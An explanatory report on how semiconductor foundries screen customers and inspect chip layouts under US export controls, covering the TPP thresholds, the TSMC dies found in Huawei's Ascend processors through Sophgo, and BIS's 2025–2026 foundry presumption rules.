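# Foundry Customer Screening and Inspection of Submitted Chip Layouts

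## What a foundry receives from a customer, and what it would have to check

A semiconductor foundry manufactures chips designed by others. Many of the best-known companies in advanced processors, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple, own no factory that could make their products, so they order them from a foundry such as TSMC in Taiwan or Samsung in South Korea. Customer screening is how the foundry tries to establish who has placed an order and on whose behalf. Layout inspection means examining the design file before manufacture to find out what sort of chip it describes.

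Interest in customer screening and layout inspection has grown because of US export controls. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the chips that train and run large AI systems, and a company that cannot buy such a chip may try to have one made under another name. In 2024 investigators found TSMC dies (a die is one piece of silicon cut from a wafer) inside AI processors from Huawei, a Chinese company that may not receive them without a US license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls. Its rule *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) put reporting duties on foundries because only a few of them can make such chips, while they work with many designers and packaging companies.

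How much a foundry can verify depends on what it holds, and it holds less than an outsider might expect.

### From source code to layout

To design an accelerator, a chip built mainly for the arithmetic of AI training and inference, engineers begin by writing code in a hardware description language, usually Verilog or VHDL. One line may specify a unit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers and adds a third. This operation, called multiply-accumulate, makes up most of the arithmetic in a neural network. The code has named modules, comments and a visible structure, so an engineer who reads it can usually work out what the chip is for. The designer keeps this code and, as a rule, also keeps the datasheet and the software that will run on the finished chip.

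A synthesis program then translates the code into a netlist, a list of the circuit's components and the connections between them. Most of the components are standard cells, which are small circuits, such as a logic gate or a one-bit storage element, that the foundry or a library vendor has already drawn for the manufacturing process being used. The multiply-accumulate unit becomes roughly a thousand of these cells, containing several thousand transistors.

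Place-and-route software positions every cell on the die and draws the wires. It produces the layout, a GDSII or OASIS file that contains only shapes, sorted by layer. The layout also includes memory arrays, usually made by a generator program that the foundry or a vendor supplies, and hard macros, which are finished blocks of layout that the designer buys and places unchanged. The circuits that connect an accelerator to its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside the processor, are a common example of a hard macro. In the layout, the multiplier is a patch of ordinary gates, often intermingled with gates from neighboring logic, and the file need not label it.

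Sending the finished layout to the foundry is called tape-out. Some designers rely on another company to reach this stage. Google has worked with Broadcom on its tensor processing units, and design-service companies such as Taiwan's Global Unichip, whose largest shareholder is TSMC, produce layouts from a client's netlist or sometimes its source description. The intermediary then knows far more about the chip than the foundry does, and the foundry's records may list only the intermediary as the customer.

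### What the foundry does with the file

The foundry's own interest in the file is whether it can manufacture the chip. Before design work starts, it gives the customer a design kit containing the rules of the process, such as how narrow a wire may be, how close two wires may run, and how much of each layer metal must cover. A design-rule check compares every shape in the layout with those rules. The designer runs this check before tape-out, and the foundry usually runs it again on the submitted file because a violation can ruin wafers. The check does not test what the chip does, so a washing-machine controller and an AI accelerator pass or fail on the same grounds.

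The layout-versus-schematic check comes closer to examining what the chip does. The program identifies transistors by finding where a shape on the gate layer crosses a region of active silicon. It then traces the wires between them, rebuilds a netlist, and compares it with the designer's own. Because the comparison requires the designer's netlist, the designer normally runs the check before tape-out and is responsible for the result. A foundry that takes in a finished layout therefore usually does not receive a netlist. It gets one mainly when the foundry or an affiliate has taken on the physical design.

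A foundry could rebuild a transistor-level netlist without asking the customer for anything, because extraction, the first half of the check, needs only the layout and the foundry's own rule file. The Bureau of Industry and Security already assumes foundries have this kind of capability, since it lets them settle borderline cases by running standard verification tools on the GDS file to estimate how many transistors a die contains. But the extracted netlist contains billions of connected transistors with no reliable names attached, and recognizing the design as an AI accelerator takes a further step that no routine manufacturing check includes.

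If a design uses the foundry's own standard cells and memory blocks, the foundry knows exactly what each one is, and the customer cannot easily prevent this. Designers sometimes submit only the outline of a licensed block and leave the foundry to insert the full geometry.

BIS wrote in the 2025 rule that contracts could prohibit a foundry from analyzing confidential material such as a design file, and that performance is hard to judge from a design file in any case. It offered this as its understanding and cited no particular contract, so it is unclear how common such clauses are. A regulator could presumably override them, but judging performance from the file would still be difficult.

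### Masks, wafers and the package

Once the layout passes, the foundry adjusts the shapes to compensate for the optics of its machines and writes them onto masks, the stencils through which light prints each layer. An advanced chip needs several dozen masks. Every wafer of that design uses the same set, so one inspection at tape-out covers all later production unless the design is revised. To fix a fault or make a change, a designer can submit new geometry for a few upper wiring layers and keep the rest. Rewiring can alter what a circuit does, so an inspection regime would have to check these resubmissions too.

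After fabrication, the wafer is tested with needle-like probes. The designer normally supplies the test program, which applies patterns of inputs and compares the outputs with expected values. Whoever runs it learns how many dies work and perhaps at what speed, but not what the patterns mean.

A foundry may not see how its dies are packaged into the final product. The printing field of a current lithography machine limits a die to about 858 square millimeters, so the makers of the largest accelerators combine several dies and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in one package. Some foundries do this packaging themselves. Otherwise the wafers go to an outside packaging company, known as an OSAT (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test). The OSAT sees how many dies and memory stacks are in each package and how they connect, which the foundry does not see, but it does not see the layout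 of the dies.

The Bureau of Industry and Security describes how a customer could exploit the split between foundry and packaging company by ordering a die just below the limit at which the foundry would start asking questions, then hiring a packaging company to build it into a product that exceeds the performance threshold. The Bureau therefore based the controls on things that someone in the supply chain can measure. The foundry immediately knows which manufacturing process (node) it is using, and it can confirm the final product's transistor count with the packaging company. Both are proxies for performance, which the law targets but which is harder to determine.

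### The quantity the law cares about

That quantity is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, and the bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. BIS adds up the result over all processing units on the chip. If the chip supports several bit lengths, the highest TPP counts. The factor of 2 follows the industry convention of counting one multiplication plus one addition as two operations. A datasheet's figure for trillions of operations per second already includes this factor, so it only needs to be multiplied by the bit length. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second has a TPP of 300 × 16 = 4,800, as does one that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

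Performance density is TPP divided by die area in square millimeters, counting only logic dies from processes with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that foundries adopted at around the 16-nanometer generation. Under the 2025 text, the export classification for the most powerful data-center chips, 3A090.a, covers a chip that has either

- a TPP of 4,800 or more, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more together with a performance density of 5.92 or more.

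A die of 811 square millimeters, close to the largest that a machine can print, would have a density of 5.92 if its TPP were exactly 4,800, so the density test covers smaller dies with the same density. Chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt if their designer neither designed nor markets them for data centers. Most of BIS's November 2026 rule deals with other matters, and *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists no changes to these thresholds.

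Nvidia's H100, an AI accelerator launched in 2022, has a TPP more than three times the threshold. Nvidia's datasheet for the most powerful version lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second with "sparsity", a technique that skips multiplications by zero. BIS counts only the rate without sparsity, which is half as high, about 989.5 trillion. Multiplying by 16 gives a TPP of roughly 15,800, and dividing that by the die area of 814 square millimeters gives a performance density of about 19.4. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026), an article on the November 2026 rule, gives a similar figure. It relays a TechCrunch estimate that 12 million TPP corresponds to about 750 H100 or H200 chips, or 16,000 TPP each.

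The numbers in that calculation came from a datasheet, not a layout, and BIS itself tells companies to assume the highest rate that the manufacturer claims in its manual or brochure. Suppose a foundry tried to work out TPP independently and found 100,000 units in the geometry, each able to complete one 16-bit multiply-accumulate operation per clock cycle. At 1.5 gigahertz the chip would perform 150 trillion of these operations a second, for a TPP of exactly 4,800. At 1.2 gigahertz the same geometry would have a TPP of 3,840, and whether 3A090.a covers the chip would depend on its area and its market. The foundry could estimate how fast the circuit is able to run, since it knows its own transistors, but the file doesn't include the speed at which the designer intends to sell the chip or the designer's marketing plan.

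The difficulty is greatest for chips near the threshold. An H100 would be far over it at any plausible clock speed, so a foundry that could count the multipliers even roughly could tell. Chips built to train large models cheaply tend to be more like an H100 than like a borderline case. But designers who want to avoid notice have a strong incentive to stay near the threshold or to split the work among several dies.

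### Why US rules bind a foundry in Taiwan or Korea

TSMC and Samsung are foreign companies with most of their factories outside the United States, but BIS claims jurisdiction over certain foreign-made goods produced with US technology, software or tools under its foreign direct product rules. A chip can fall under these rules because it is the direct product of US technology or software, or because it is made by a plant, or a major piece of equipment in a plant, that is itself such a product. BIS holds that nobody can currently make advanced chips without such US inputs. A wafer that a Taiwanese company processes on American machines, from a layout that a Chinese customer drew with American software, may therefore need a US license before it goes to that customer, even if it never enters the United States.

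The claim is limited because each rule applies only to a particular combination of items, destinations, users or uses, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains. The rule for advanced computing chips now applies to shipments to any destination, and Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept that scope in November 2026 while it rescinded most of the regulation that had introduced a worldwide licensing system. Foundries also have a commercial reason to comply, because they would struggle to replace the equipment and software on which BIS bases its claim.

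Other controls depend on who the customer is. Paul, Weiss' *New Commerce Rule Applies Entity List and Other Restrictions* (2025) describes the Entity List as a list of foreign people and organizations to which exporters may not send specified goods, software or technology without a license, which BIS often presumes it will refuse. A committee chaired by BIS maintains the list. Some entries carry a "footnote 4", which extends the restriction to chips that foreign companies make with US technology. In October 2023, BIS added 13 Chinese organizations involved in advanced chip development. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, BIS made clear that foundries would need a license to send chips to these organizations or anyone acting on their behalf. A foundry would therefore also need a license to fill an order placed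 through a front company, but it may not be able to tell that the customer is one.

Ownership complicates this further. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to foreign affiliates in which listed parties own 50 percent or more. It later suspended the extension, and the suspension is currently set to end on January 10, 2027, according to *Commerce Seeks Comments on Foreign Tech Availability Rules*, a page from the policy-tracking service PRIA.

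### Three questions for a foundry

A foundry that wants to avoid making a prohibited chip, or that a government has told to help, has three things to find out.

The layout is almost no help in identifying who is ordering, because polygons carry no trustworthy mark of origin. The foundry has to work from company records, payment details, addresses and the customer's answers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires foreign foundries to look for direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

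To judge what a chip can do, the foundry can use the process, the die area and the geometry, all of which it knows, and it may also know the package. It usually has no independent knowledge of the clock speed, the software or the market, so it has to rely on the designer's statement or on some measurable substitute.

Some proposals for governing AI chips depend on a control block, an on-chip circuit that limits or reports how the chip is used, for instance by checking its location or license. If a government required one, the foundry would be the last company able to notice that it was missing before the chip was made. If someone had given the foundry a reference to compare against, looking for the control block would be easier than working out the purpose of an unknown circuit.

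## How dies made by TSMC ended up in Huawei's processors

In October 2024 a Canadian research firm took apart one of Huawei's AI accelerators and found a die from TSMC, which had stopped supplying Huawei four years earlier. The Chinese chip designer Sophgo had reportedly ordered an identical die in its own name. The US foundry rule of January 2025 was a response to this case. It is also the best-known case of a foundry making a chip that apparently belonged to someone other than the customer that ordered it. Several important facts about the case still depend on unnamed sources or outside estimates.

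### From the cutoff to the Sophgo orders

The US government put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019. In 2020 it extended the restriction to chips that foreign companies make for Huawei with US technology, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders (Fortune, 2024). TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei in September 2020, according to its annual report for 2024.

By then TSMC knew Huawei's accelerators well, having manufactured the Ascend 910, Huawei's processor for training AI models, on a version of its 7-nanometer process. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC*, the 910 is a package that holds a compute die, a smaller input-output die and four stacks of high-bandwidth memory. The compute die does nearly all the arithmetic and is the part for which Huawei most needs an advanced foundry. After the cutoff, Huawei released a successor, the Ascend 910B,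 which press reports said was made by the Chinese foundry SMIC.

In 2023 and 2024, Sophgo ordered wafers from TSMC. Sophgo has ties to Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency mining equipment, and sold AI and server processors, so an order for an AI die would not have looked unusual. Sophgo was not on the Entity List at the time.

### The teardown and TSMC's response

On 18 October 2024, TSMC said it would work with the authorities as necessary, in response to a press report that the Commerce Department was looking into whether the company had made AI and smartphone chips for Huawei. Four days later, Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) attributed the interest to a teardown by TechInsights, a firm that analyzes chips for paying clients. People familiar with an unpublished report said TechInsights had dismantled at least one of Huawei's accelerators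 and found a TSMC-made Ascend 910B chip inside.

A laboratory can identify a die's manufacturer without help from the company that sold it. The laboratory removes the package, photographs the die and cuts through it to measure the structures under an electron microscope. Each foundry's process has its own transistor gate spacing, wire dimensions and standard cells, so the measurements help identify the foundry. TechInsights has not made its full report public, but TSMC has never disputed that it made the die.

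TSMC said that it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020, that it had "proactively communicated" with the Commerce Department, and that it knew of no investigation into itself. But Tom's Hardware later added, citing Reuters, that TSMC had notified the US government only after TechInsights published its findings. The report circulated privately before the press learned of it, so it is unclear which date "published" refers to. The timing matters because it shows whether TSMC's own checks caught the problem. By Reuters' account, an outside laboratory found it after the dies had reached Huawei.

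In another early account, reported by Tom's Hardware, TSMC had indicated that week that it had uncovered and refused an attempt by Huawei to have the 910B made through a proxy. That may describe a later order, but the account must be incomplete, because the dies were already in finished products.

TSMC then suspended shipments to Sophgo. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Halts Shipments to Chinese Firm Sophgo* (2024) relayed a Reuters report, based on two sources, that Sophgo had ordered chips identical to the one in the 910B. In a statement on its website, Sophgo said that it had never had any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei, and that it had sent TSMC a detailed investigation report to show this.

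In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping chips of 7 nanometers or below to China if they could be used for AI. In January 2025 it put Sophgo on the Entity List, and BIS issued the foundry rule.

### How many dies Huawei obtained

Nobody with access to TSMC's shipping records has published a figure. The estimates come from analysts, and politicians have repeated them.

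Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the RAND think tank, estimated that TSMC made nearly three million chips that matched Sophgo's design and probably ended up with Huawei. Reuters reported his estimate in April 2025, in an article that the Philippine newspaper BusinessWorld reprinted as *TSMC could face $1 billion or more fine from US probe*. In a letter of 6 August 2026, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, put the value of the wafers at roughly $500 million and the number of dies in the "millions", citing the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis for both (House Select Committee on China, 2026).

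The two estimates are reasonably consistent. If a 7-nanometer wafer cost about $10,000, a commonly quoted price, $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers. Three million dies would then be 60 usable dies per wafer. A 300-millimeter wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimeters, so each usable die would account for about 1,180 of them, including waste at the edges and defective dies. That is plausible for a compute die of 600 to 700 square millimeters. The calculation shows that neither estimate is absurd, but it doesn't confirm them, since the analysts may have worked from overlapping information.

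Some accounts of the estimate are less careful. At a House hearing in July 2026, Representative Young Kim attributed the figure of about three million AI chips to TechInsights, according to UDN's *美商務部次長：為中國空殼公司生產晶片違反規定*, a Chinese-language report on the hearing. Reuters had attributed it to Heim. Others have counted three million finished processors, but Heim estimated the number of dies, and Huawei's newer Ascend 910C uses two in each package. Three million dies would make at most 1.5 million 910C processors.

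### The Ascend 910C

In August 2025 TechInsights (2025) announced that it had received an Ascend 910C and completed an initial analysis of its components. It sent the findings to subscribers, and Bloomberg made them public in early October. According to Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C*, TechInsights found that Huawei had packaged TSMC dies with older-generation high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

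TSMC replied that TechInsights had already analyzed this die in October 2024, and that it was neither newer nor made with better technology. It added that production and sales of the chip had stopped that month. If that is right, the teardown revealed no new breach, and Huawei was still using up its stock a year after the supply ended.

Notebookcheck reported that Huawei was expected to produce 653,000 of its 910C processors, which would use about 1.3 million dies, and that it had enough TSMC dies to continue production until the summer of 2026. Notebookcheck expected memory to become the bottleneck first. A foundry that makes a prohibited die for a year or two can therefore supply its buyer for much longer, even if it stops production once someone notices.

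TSMC's reply also weakens two innocent explanations that Tom's Hardware suggested in October 2024. Huawei might have been using up dies it bought before September 2020, or the US government might have quietly granted a license. The writer already doubted that Huawei had stockpiled enough dies for the more than half a million processors it was thought to be selling in 2024. TSMC has now said it was still making the die until October 2024, so old stock cannot be the explanation. A license would be hard to reconcile with the Commerce Department's order of November 2024 and TSMC's decision to report the matter.

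### How the dies got from Sophgo to Huawei

In its 2024 annual report, TSMC disclosed that in October 2024 it had told US and Taiwanese authorities that a customer's chip "might have been diverted to a restricted entity" or incorporated into that entity's product. TSMC did not name the customer or the entity, and it added no detail about the customer's identity when it repeated the disclosure a year later.

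The evidence linking Sophgo to the dies comes from unnamed people who spoke to Reuters and from Sophgo's presence on the Entity List. BIS can list a company without proving a violation if it has reasonable cause to believe that the company is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. The listing therefore shows that BIS suspected Sophgo of such activities, but not exactly what Sophgo did.

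Members of Congress have gone further. Moolenaar called Sophgo Huawei's "front company" and wrote that it ordered the wafers as if they were its own products, then diverted them to Huawei. Kim spoke of a shell company. TechSpot, citing Reuters, reported that Huawei gave its chip designs to Sophgo, which passed them to TSMC. BusinessWorld's version of the Reuters story is more cautious, stating that Sophgo's chip matched the one in Huawei's processor and that Sophgo could not be reached for comment.

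No public record shows how the dies physically moved from Sophgo to Huawei. TrendForce's summary of the first Reuters report noted that this was unclear, and later accounts have not explained it. The dies could have gone through a packaging company, a trading company or several of each.

Still, Sophgo's denial is hard to reconcile with the reports that the two chips were identical. To work in Huawei's processor, a compute die has to exchange data with Huawei's input-output die over a matching interface and run the instructions that Huawei's software produces. If Sophgo ordered the same die, the design almost certainly came from Huawei. Sophgo's managers might not have known this if someone else brought them the design, but a chip company would normally ask whose design it was before submitting such a large die to TSMC. This argument depends on the two designs matching, and neither TSMC nor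 BIS has published a comparison.

The Commerce Department has not publicly accused TSMC of knowing that the dies were for Huawei, and no evidence that it knew has become public.

### What TSMC could have noticed

Tom's Hardware argued in October 2024 that the Ascend 910 was so complex that Huawei could not have used an intermediary and made TSMC believe the intermediary had developed it. TSMC had also made the original Ascend 910, so it presumably had Huawei's old layout in its archives.

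This argument depends on TSMC having seen the whole product, but Sophgo reportedly ordered only the compute die and did not need to show TSMC the memory, the input-output die or the package. It also depends on the new die resembling the old one closely enough for someone to recognize it, and therefore on how much of the earlier design Huawei reused. Someone at TSMC would also have had to look for the resemblance. TSMC manufactured 12,682 products for 534 customers in 2025, according to its annual report for that year, and the routine checks before manufacture test whether a design can be built but do not cover its origin.

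I think Heim's narrower criticism can support a stronger case than the idea that TSMC must have recognized Huawei's work.

It did not require TSMC to connect the order with Huawei. He said the design was for AI and TSMC should not have made it for a company headquartered in China, especially given the risk that it would reach a restricted company.

US law partly supports the criticism, because two separate restrictions could apply to the order. The Huawei restriction depends on whether the supplier knew the chips were for Huawei, and BIS counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge. The restriction on powerful AI chips applies to any customer in China, whoever the final user is, so TSMC could have needed a license even if Sophgo had been what it claimed to be.

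Whether the die needed a license depends on its total processing performance (TPP). SemiAnalysis estimates that the 910C performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 390 trillion for each of its two dies. Multiplying by the bit length gives a TPP of 390 × 16 = 6,240 per die, well above the threshold of 4,800. By that estimate, a die shipped to Sophgo in China in 2024 would have needed a license. The earliest orders are less clear, because until November 2023 the classification also required a fast data connection to other chips, so a designer could avoid it by slowing that connection.

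The defense of TSMC is that, from what it could see, nothing in the order was plainly illegal. Sophgo was on no restricted list, foundries could lawfully make many AI chips for Chinese designers, and TSMC had to rely largely on the customer for information about the chip's performance. Moolenaar, a critic of Sophgo, accepts part of this. He wrote that before the 2025 foundry rule, Chinese companies or their fronts "could simply lie" to a chipmaker about a chip's specifications and its final user. Knowing what Sophgo told TSMC about this die would do much to settle how much blame TSMC deserves, but that information is not public.

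TSMC wrote in its annual report for 2024 that its place in the supply chain limits what it can see of the final product and its user, and that business partners or third parties "with an intent of circumvention" might divert chips. In the report for 2025, it added that export controls often depend on performance characteristics that foundries may not be able to verify independently. The addition is self-serving, since a company under investigation has reason to stress what it could not have known, but it agrees with what BIS wrote about the difficulty of judging performance from a design file.

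The size of the order might have been a warning sign, but only relative to the size of the customer. Even if all $500 million had fallen in 2024, it would have been about half a percent of TSMC's $90 billion revenue that year, but for Sophgo it was an enormous purchase. A designer that receives millions of large AI dies needs memory, packaging and buyers for them, and a foundry could have asked who the buyers were.

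### The penalty that TSMC has not paid

Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more to settle the investigation, citing two people familiar with the matter. The figure came from the maximum fine under the export control regulations, which is twice the value of the transactions. It is consistent with the SemiAnalysis estimate that the wafers were worth $500 million. BIS had not announced a penalty of that size.

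Reuters also reported that no public action had been taken against TSMC. The Commerce Department usually begins with a proposed charging letter, which lists the dates and value of the alleged violations and explains how it calculated the penalty. The company then has 30 days to respond. Over the following months, some outlets wrote as though TSMC had already been fined, including Notebookcheck, which said in October 2025 that the company "got fined $1 billion".

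Later documents contradict the claim that TSMC had paid a $1 billion penalty. In February 2026 Applied Materials, a US maker of chip manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million over shipments to SMIC. Mondaq's *Applied Materials Enforcement Action* called this the second-highest penalty BIS had ever imposed in a stand-alone case, which could not be true if TSMC had already paid $1 billion. TSMC's annual report for 2025 lists a patent dispute as its only material legal proceeding and says the company is still cooperating with the authorities on the diverted chip. Moolenaar still called the penalty "potential" in August 2026.

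As of December 2026, BIS has not announced any charge against TSMC or settlement with it. The matter may still be open, because the Commerce Department can send a proposed charging letter without publishing it. Civil liability under the export rules generally does not require proof of intent. TSMC acknowledges in its annual report that it could be found in violation if a customer's product turns out to need a license that TSMC did not have.

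Other settlements suggest how much a penalty might vary:

| Company | Settlement | Value of shipments | Penalty | Penalty as a share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate (hard drives to Huawei) | 2023 | over $1.1 billion | $300 million | about 27% |
| Applied Materials (equipment to SMIC) | February 2026 | about $126 million | about $252 million | 200% |
| Bosch (components to Huawei) | June 2026 | about $72 million | $36 million | about 50% |

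The Seagate figures come from the Reuters report and the Bosch figures from BIS (2026). Mondaq described Applied Materials' penalty as the statutory maximum of twice the transaction value, so the value given here is half the penalty. For $500 million of wafers, TSMC's penalty would be about $136 million at Seagate's ratio, $250 million at Bosch's or $1 billion at Applied Materials'. BIS generally treats a company more leniently if it reports a violation before the government learns of it, so the dispute over when TSMC came forward could greatly affect the size of its penalty.

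### Other customers

In January 2025 the South China Morning Post reported that TSMC had also ended its dealings with PowerAIR, a little-known company in Singapore, after a review of the client raised concerns about US export rules. Moolenaar's letter says that TSMC cut ties with "other firms over similar concerns" but does not name them. The public evidence against PowerAIR is much weaker than the evidence against Sophgo, since nobody has published a teardown that connects PowerAIR's order to a restricted product.

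A Singapore address matters because the restriction on powerful AI chips did not then apply to every destination in the same way. At the July 2026 hearing, Kim raised concerns that Chinese companies were using subsidiaries in Malaysia and Singapore to exploit gaps in the rules. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, saw no loophole. He answered that a chipmaker that supplies advanced AI chips to a front for a company from a restricted country is already breaking the rules, and that BIS can investigate. Kessler was describing what the law prohibits, but a foundry still has to find out that its customer is a front.

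An uncontrolled chip can also be mistaken for a controlled one. World Journal's *代工中國AI晶片關鍵組件傳觸美出口管制紅線 台積電回應了* relays a February 2026 NBC News report on a TechInsights teardown of the S60, an AI chip from the Chinese designer Enflame that contained a TSMC die. TechInsights first gave the chip an export classification under which selling it to a Chinese company could have been illegal. After NBC asked questions, TechInsights changed the entry to "to be determined" and then removed it, saying its analysis was unfinished. TSMC said the chip's technical features and use did not meet the criteria for a controlled AI chip.

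Here TSMC's customer was openly a Chinese AI company and nobody alleged that it had hidden its identity, so the case depended entirely on performance. TechInsights bases its classifications on information from manufacturers or other suppliers, or on whatever is available at the time. It could identify the die's manufacturer with its microscopes, but microscopy alone could not establish whether the die was legal to sell.

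TSMC now has less room to make such judgments. According to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), when the new US rule took effect on 19 November 2026, TSMC began halting some Chinese orders at 16 nanometers and below unless the customer obtained a US license.

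## The US rules that make foundries presume a chip is controlled

Since January 2025, BIS has required foundries and packaging companies to presume that any logic chip made at the 16/14-nanometer node or below falls under 3A090.a, the export classification for the most powerful data-center chips. To overcome the presumption, they must have one of a few specified kinds of evidence. In November 2026, BIS narrowed the evidence that counts when the designer has ties to China or certain other countries, and TSMC and Samsung reportedly held back shipments within days.

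The process node is a blunt criterion for presuming that a chip is controlled. Foundries introduced 16- and 14-nanometer processes about a decade ago, and they now use those processes and their successors to make chips for phones, televisions and cars as well as data centers. The presumption applies only to logic chips, a category that excludes memory chips but includes processors of every kind. It therefore initially covers a great many harmless chips, and foundries can work under it only if they can clear most of those chips quickly.

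### From a warning sign to a presumption

Before 2025, a foundry relied mostly on the designer to say whether a chip crossed the thresholds. To help, BIS published a list of warning signs, called red flags, in October 2023. Red Flag 19 covered any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. A foundry that received such an order had to assume a high likelihood that it needed a license, whatever the customer claimed about the chip. It then had to ask about the use, user and destination, and if doubts remained, ask BIS for an advisory opinion or a license.

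In the preamble to the foundry rule, BIS (2025) explained why it went further. It had found that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could reach the 3A090 thresholds, and Red Flag 19 did not help foundries check customers' claims about those chips. It had also seen "persistent efforts" to evade the controls through intermediaries and shell companies. Companies commenting on the earlier rules had asked for more detailed guidance on how to confirm that a chip stays below the thresholds. BIS presented the new rule as a response, with "bright-line" tests that a foundry could apply without judging the customer's honesty.

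Under the presumption, a foundry treats a chip as controlled from the start, and only the listed kinds of evidence can rebut it. A detailed datasheet from a designer without the right status makes no difference, even if it is accurate. A red flag, by contrast, arises only when something about an order looks wrong, and any sufficiently convincing explanation resolves it.

Morrison Foerster notes that the presumption is that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is designed or marketed for data centers. If the presumption did not cover marketing, a designer could claim the exemption for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 4,800 by calling the product a phone chip.

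### How a foundry overcomes the presumption

The preamble to the 2025 rule lists three ways out: approved designers, authorized designers and approved packaging companies. The regulation itself, in Note 1 to 3A090.a, divides them according to who vouches for the chip, which may be the designer, the foundry that packages it or an approved packaging company. As BIS first wrote the rule, a foundry could go through it like this:

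1. Check the process. If the chip is not a logic chip, or comes from an older process with flat transistors, there is no presumption and the foundry classifies the chip in the ordinary way.
2. Check the designer. If BIS has approved the designer, or the designer meets the conditions for "authorized" status, the foundry may rely on the designer's own statement of the chip's performance.
3. If the designer has neither status and the foundry packages the die itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, count the transistors in the finished package. A total below 30 billion overcomes the presumption. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, BIS provided for higher limits from 2027.
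4. If another company packages the die, the same count overcomes the presumption, provided that the company is on BIS's approved list and attests to the number.
5. If none of this applies, treat the chip as 3A090.a and find out whether the shipment needs a license.

A foundry can treat a chip with a low enough transistor count as outside 3A090.a, because BIS accepts the count as a sign that the chip falls short of the thresholds. Approved designer status only lets the foundry rely on what the designer reports, which may be that the chip is controlled. For example, Nvidia is an approved designer, and its own figures put the H100, which TSMC makes, far above the 3A090.a limit.

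BIS started with 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Boeing and the payments company Block. It initially approved 24 packaging companies. Some of them are foundries, including TSMC, Samsung, Intel and UMC, so one foundry can package another's dies and attest to the transistor count. To choose the packaging companies, BIS looked for those that already packaged advanced logic chips and were headquartered outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, then vetted each one with other agencies. These criteria excluded JCET, the largest Chinese packaging company.

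The 2025 rule therefore mainly restricted who could package a Chinese designer's chips. The designer could still order a small chip at an advanced node from TSMC, but the foundry or an approved company had to package it. This would have been an obstacle for Sophgo, because bare dies sent to an unlisted company come with no acceptable attestation, and an approved packaging company would have seen the memory stacks that Huawei puts beside the die.

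### One phone processor, before and after November 2026

In 2025 the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi introduced the XRING O1, a processor it designed itself and had made on a TSMC 3-nanometer process. The chip has 19 billion transistors and an AI unit that can perform 44 trillion operations per second. If those are 8-bit operations, as is usual for phones, the AI unit has a TPP of 44 × 8 = 352. The graphics unit adds to this, but the total is still far below 1,600, the lowest TPP at which 3A090.a can apply.

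Suppose that TSMC makes a chip for Xiaomi and the Taiwanese company ASE packages it. Under the original rule, the chip is presumed controlled because TSMC makes it on a process below 16/14 nanometers. Xiaomi cannot become an approved or authorized designer because BIS excludes companies headquartered in China. But ASE is on the approved list. Once ASE attests that the finished package has 19 billion transistors, which is below the 30 billion threshold, TSMC may ship without a license unless another control applies. If Xiaomi had sent the wafers to JCET instead, TSMC would have needed a license for the same chip.

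Since 19 November 2026, neither ASE's attestation nor TSMC's own transistor count has been enough to overcome the presumption for the XRING O1, because its designer is Chinese. TSMC must treat it as a data-center chip and apply for a license, regardless of its actual total processing performance (TPP).

The result for an otherwise identical chip now depends on where the designer comes from:

| Designer of the phone chip | January 2025 to 18 November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
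|---|---|---|
| German company with authorized status | Its own statement is enough | Its own statement is enough |
| German company without that status | Transistor count by the foundry or an approved packaging company | The same |
| Malaysian company without approved status | Transistor count by the foundry or an approved packaging company | License, unless BIS approves the designer |
| Chinese company | Transistor count by the foundry or an approved packaging company | License |

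### Nearly two years of doubt about the rule

BIS published the foundry rule on 16 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, and gave companies until 31 January to comply. A day earlier it had published the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up a worldwide licensing system for powerful AI chips with different terms for different tiers of countries. The foundry rule determined which chips a foundry had to treat as 3A090.a, and the Diffusion Rule required a license to send those chips abroad. BIS described the combined effect as a license requirement for "any destination worldwide" unless the foundry overcame the presumption.

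In May 2025, under the Trump administration, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. It did not withdraw the foundry rule, but the presumption lost much of its force outside the restricted countries. Although a foundry still had to classify an uncleared chip as 3A090.a, it was unclear which enforceable requirement, if any, called for a license if the chip was going to a customer in Germany.

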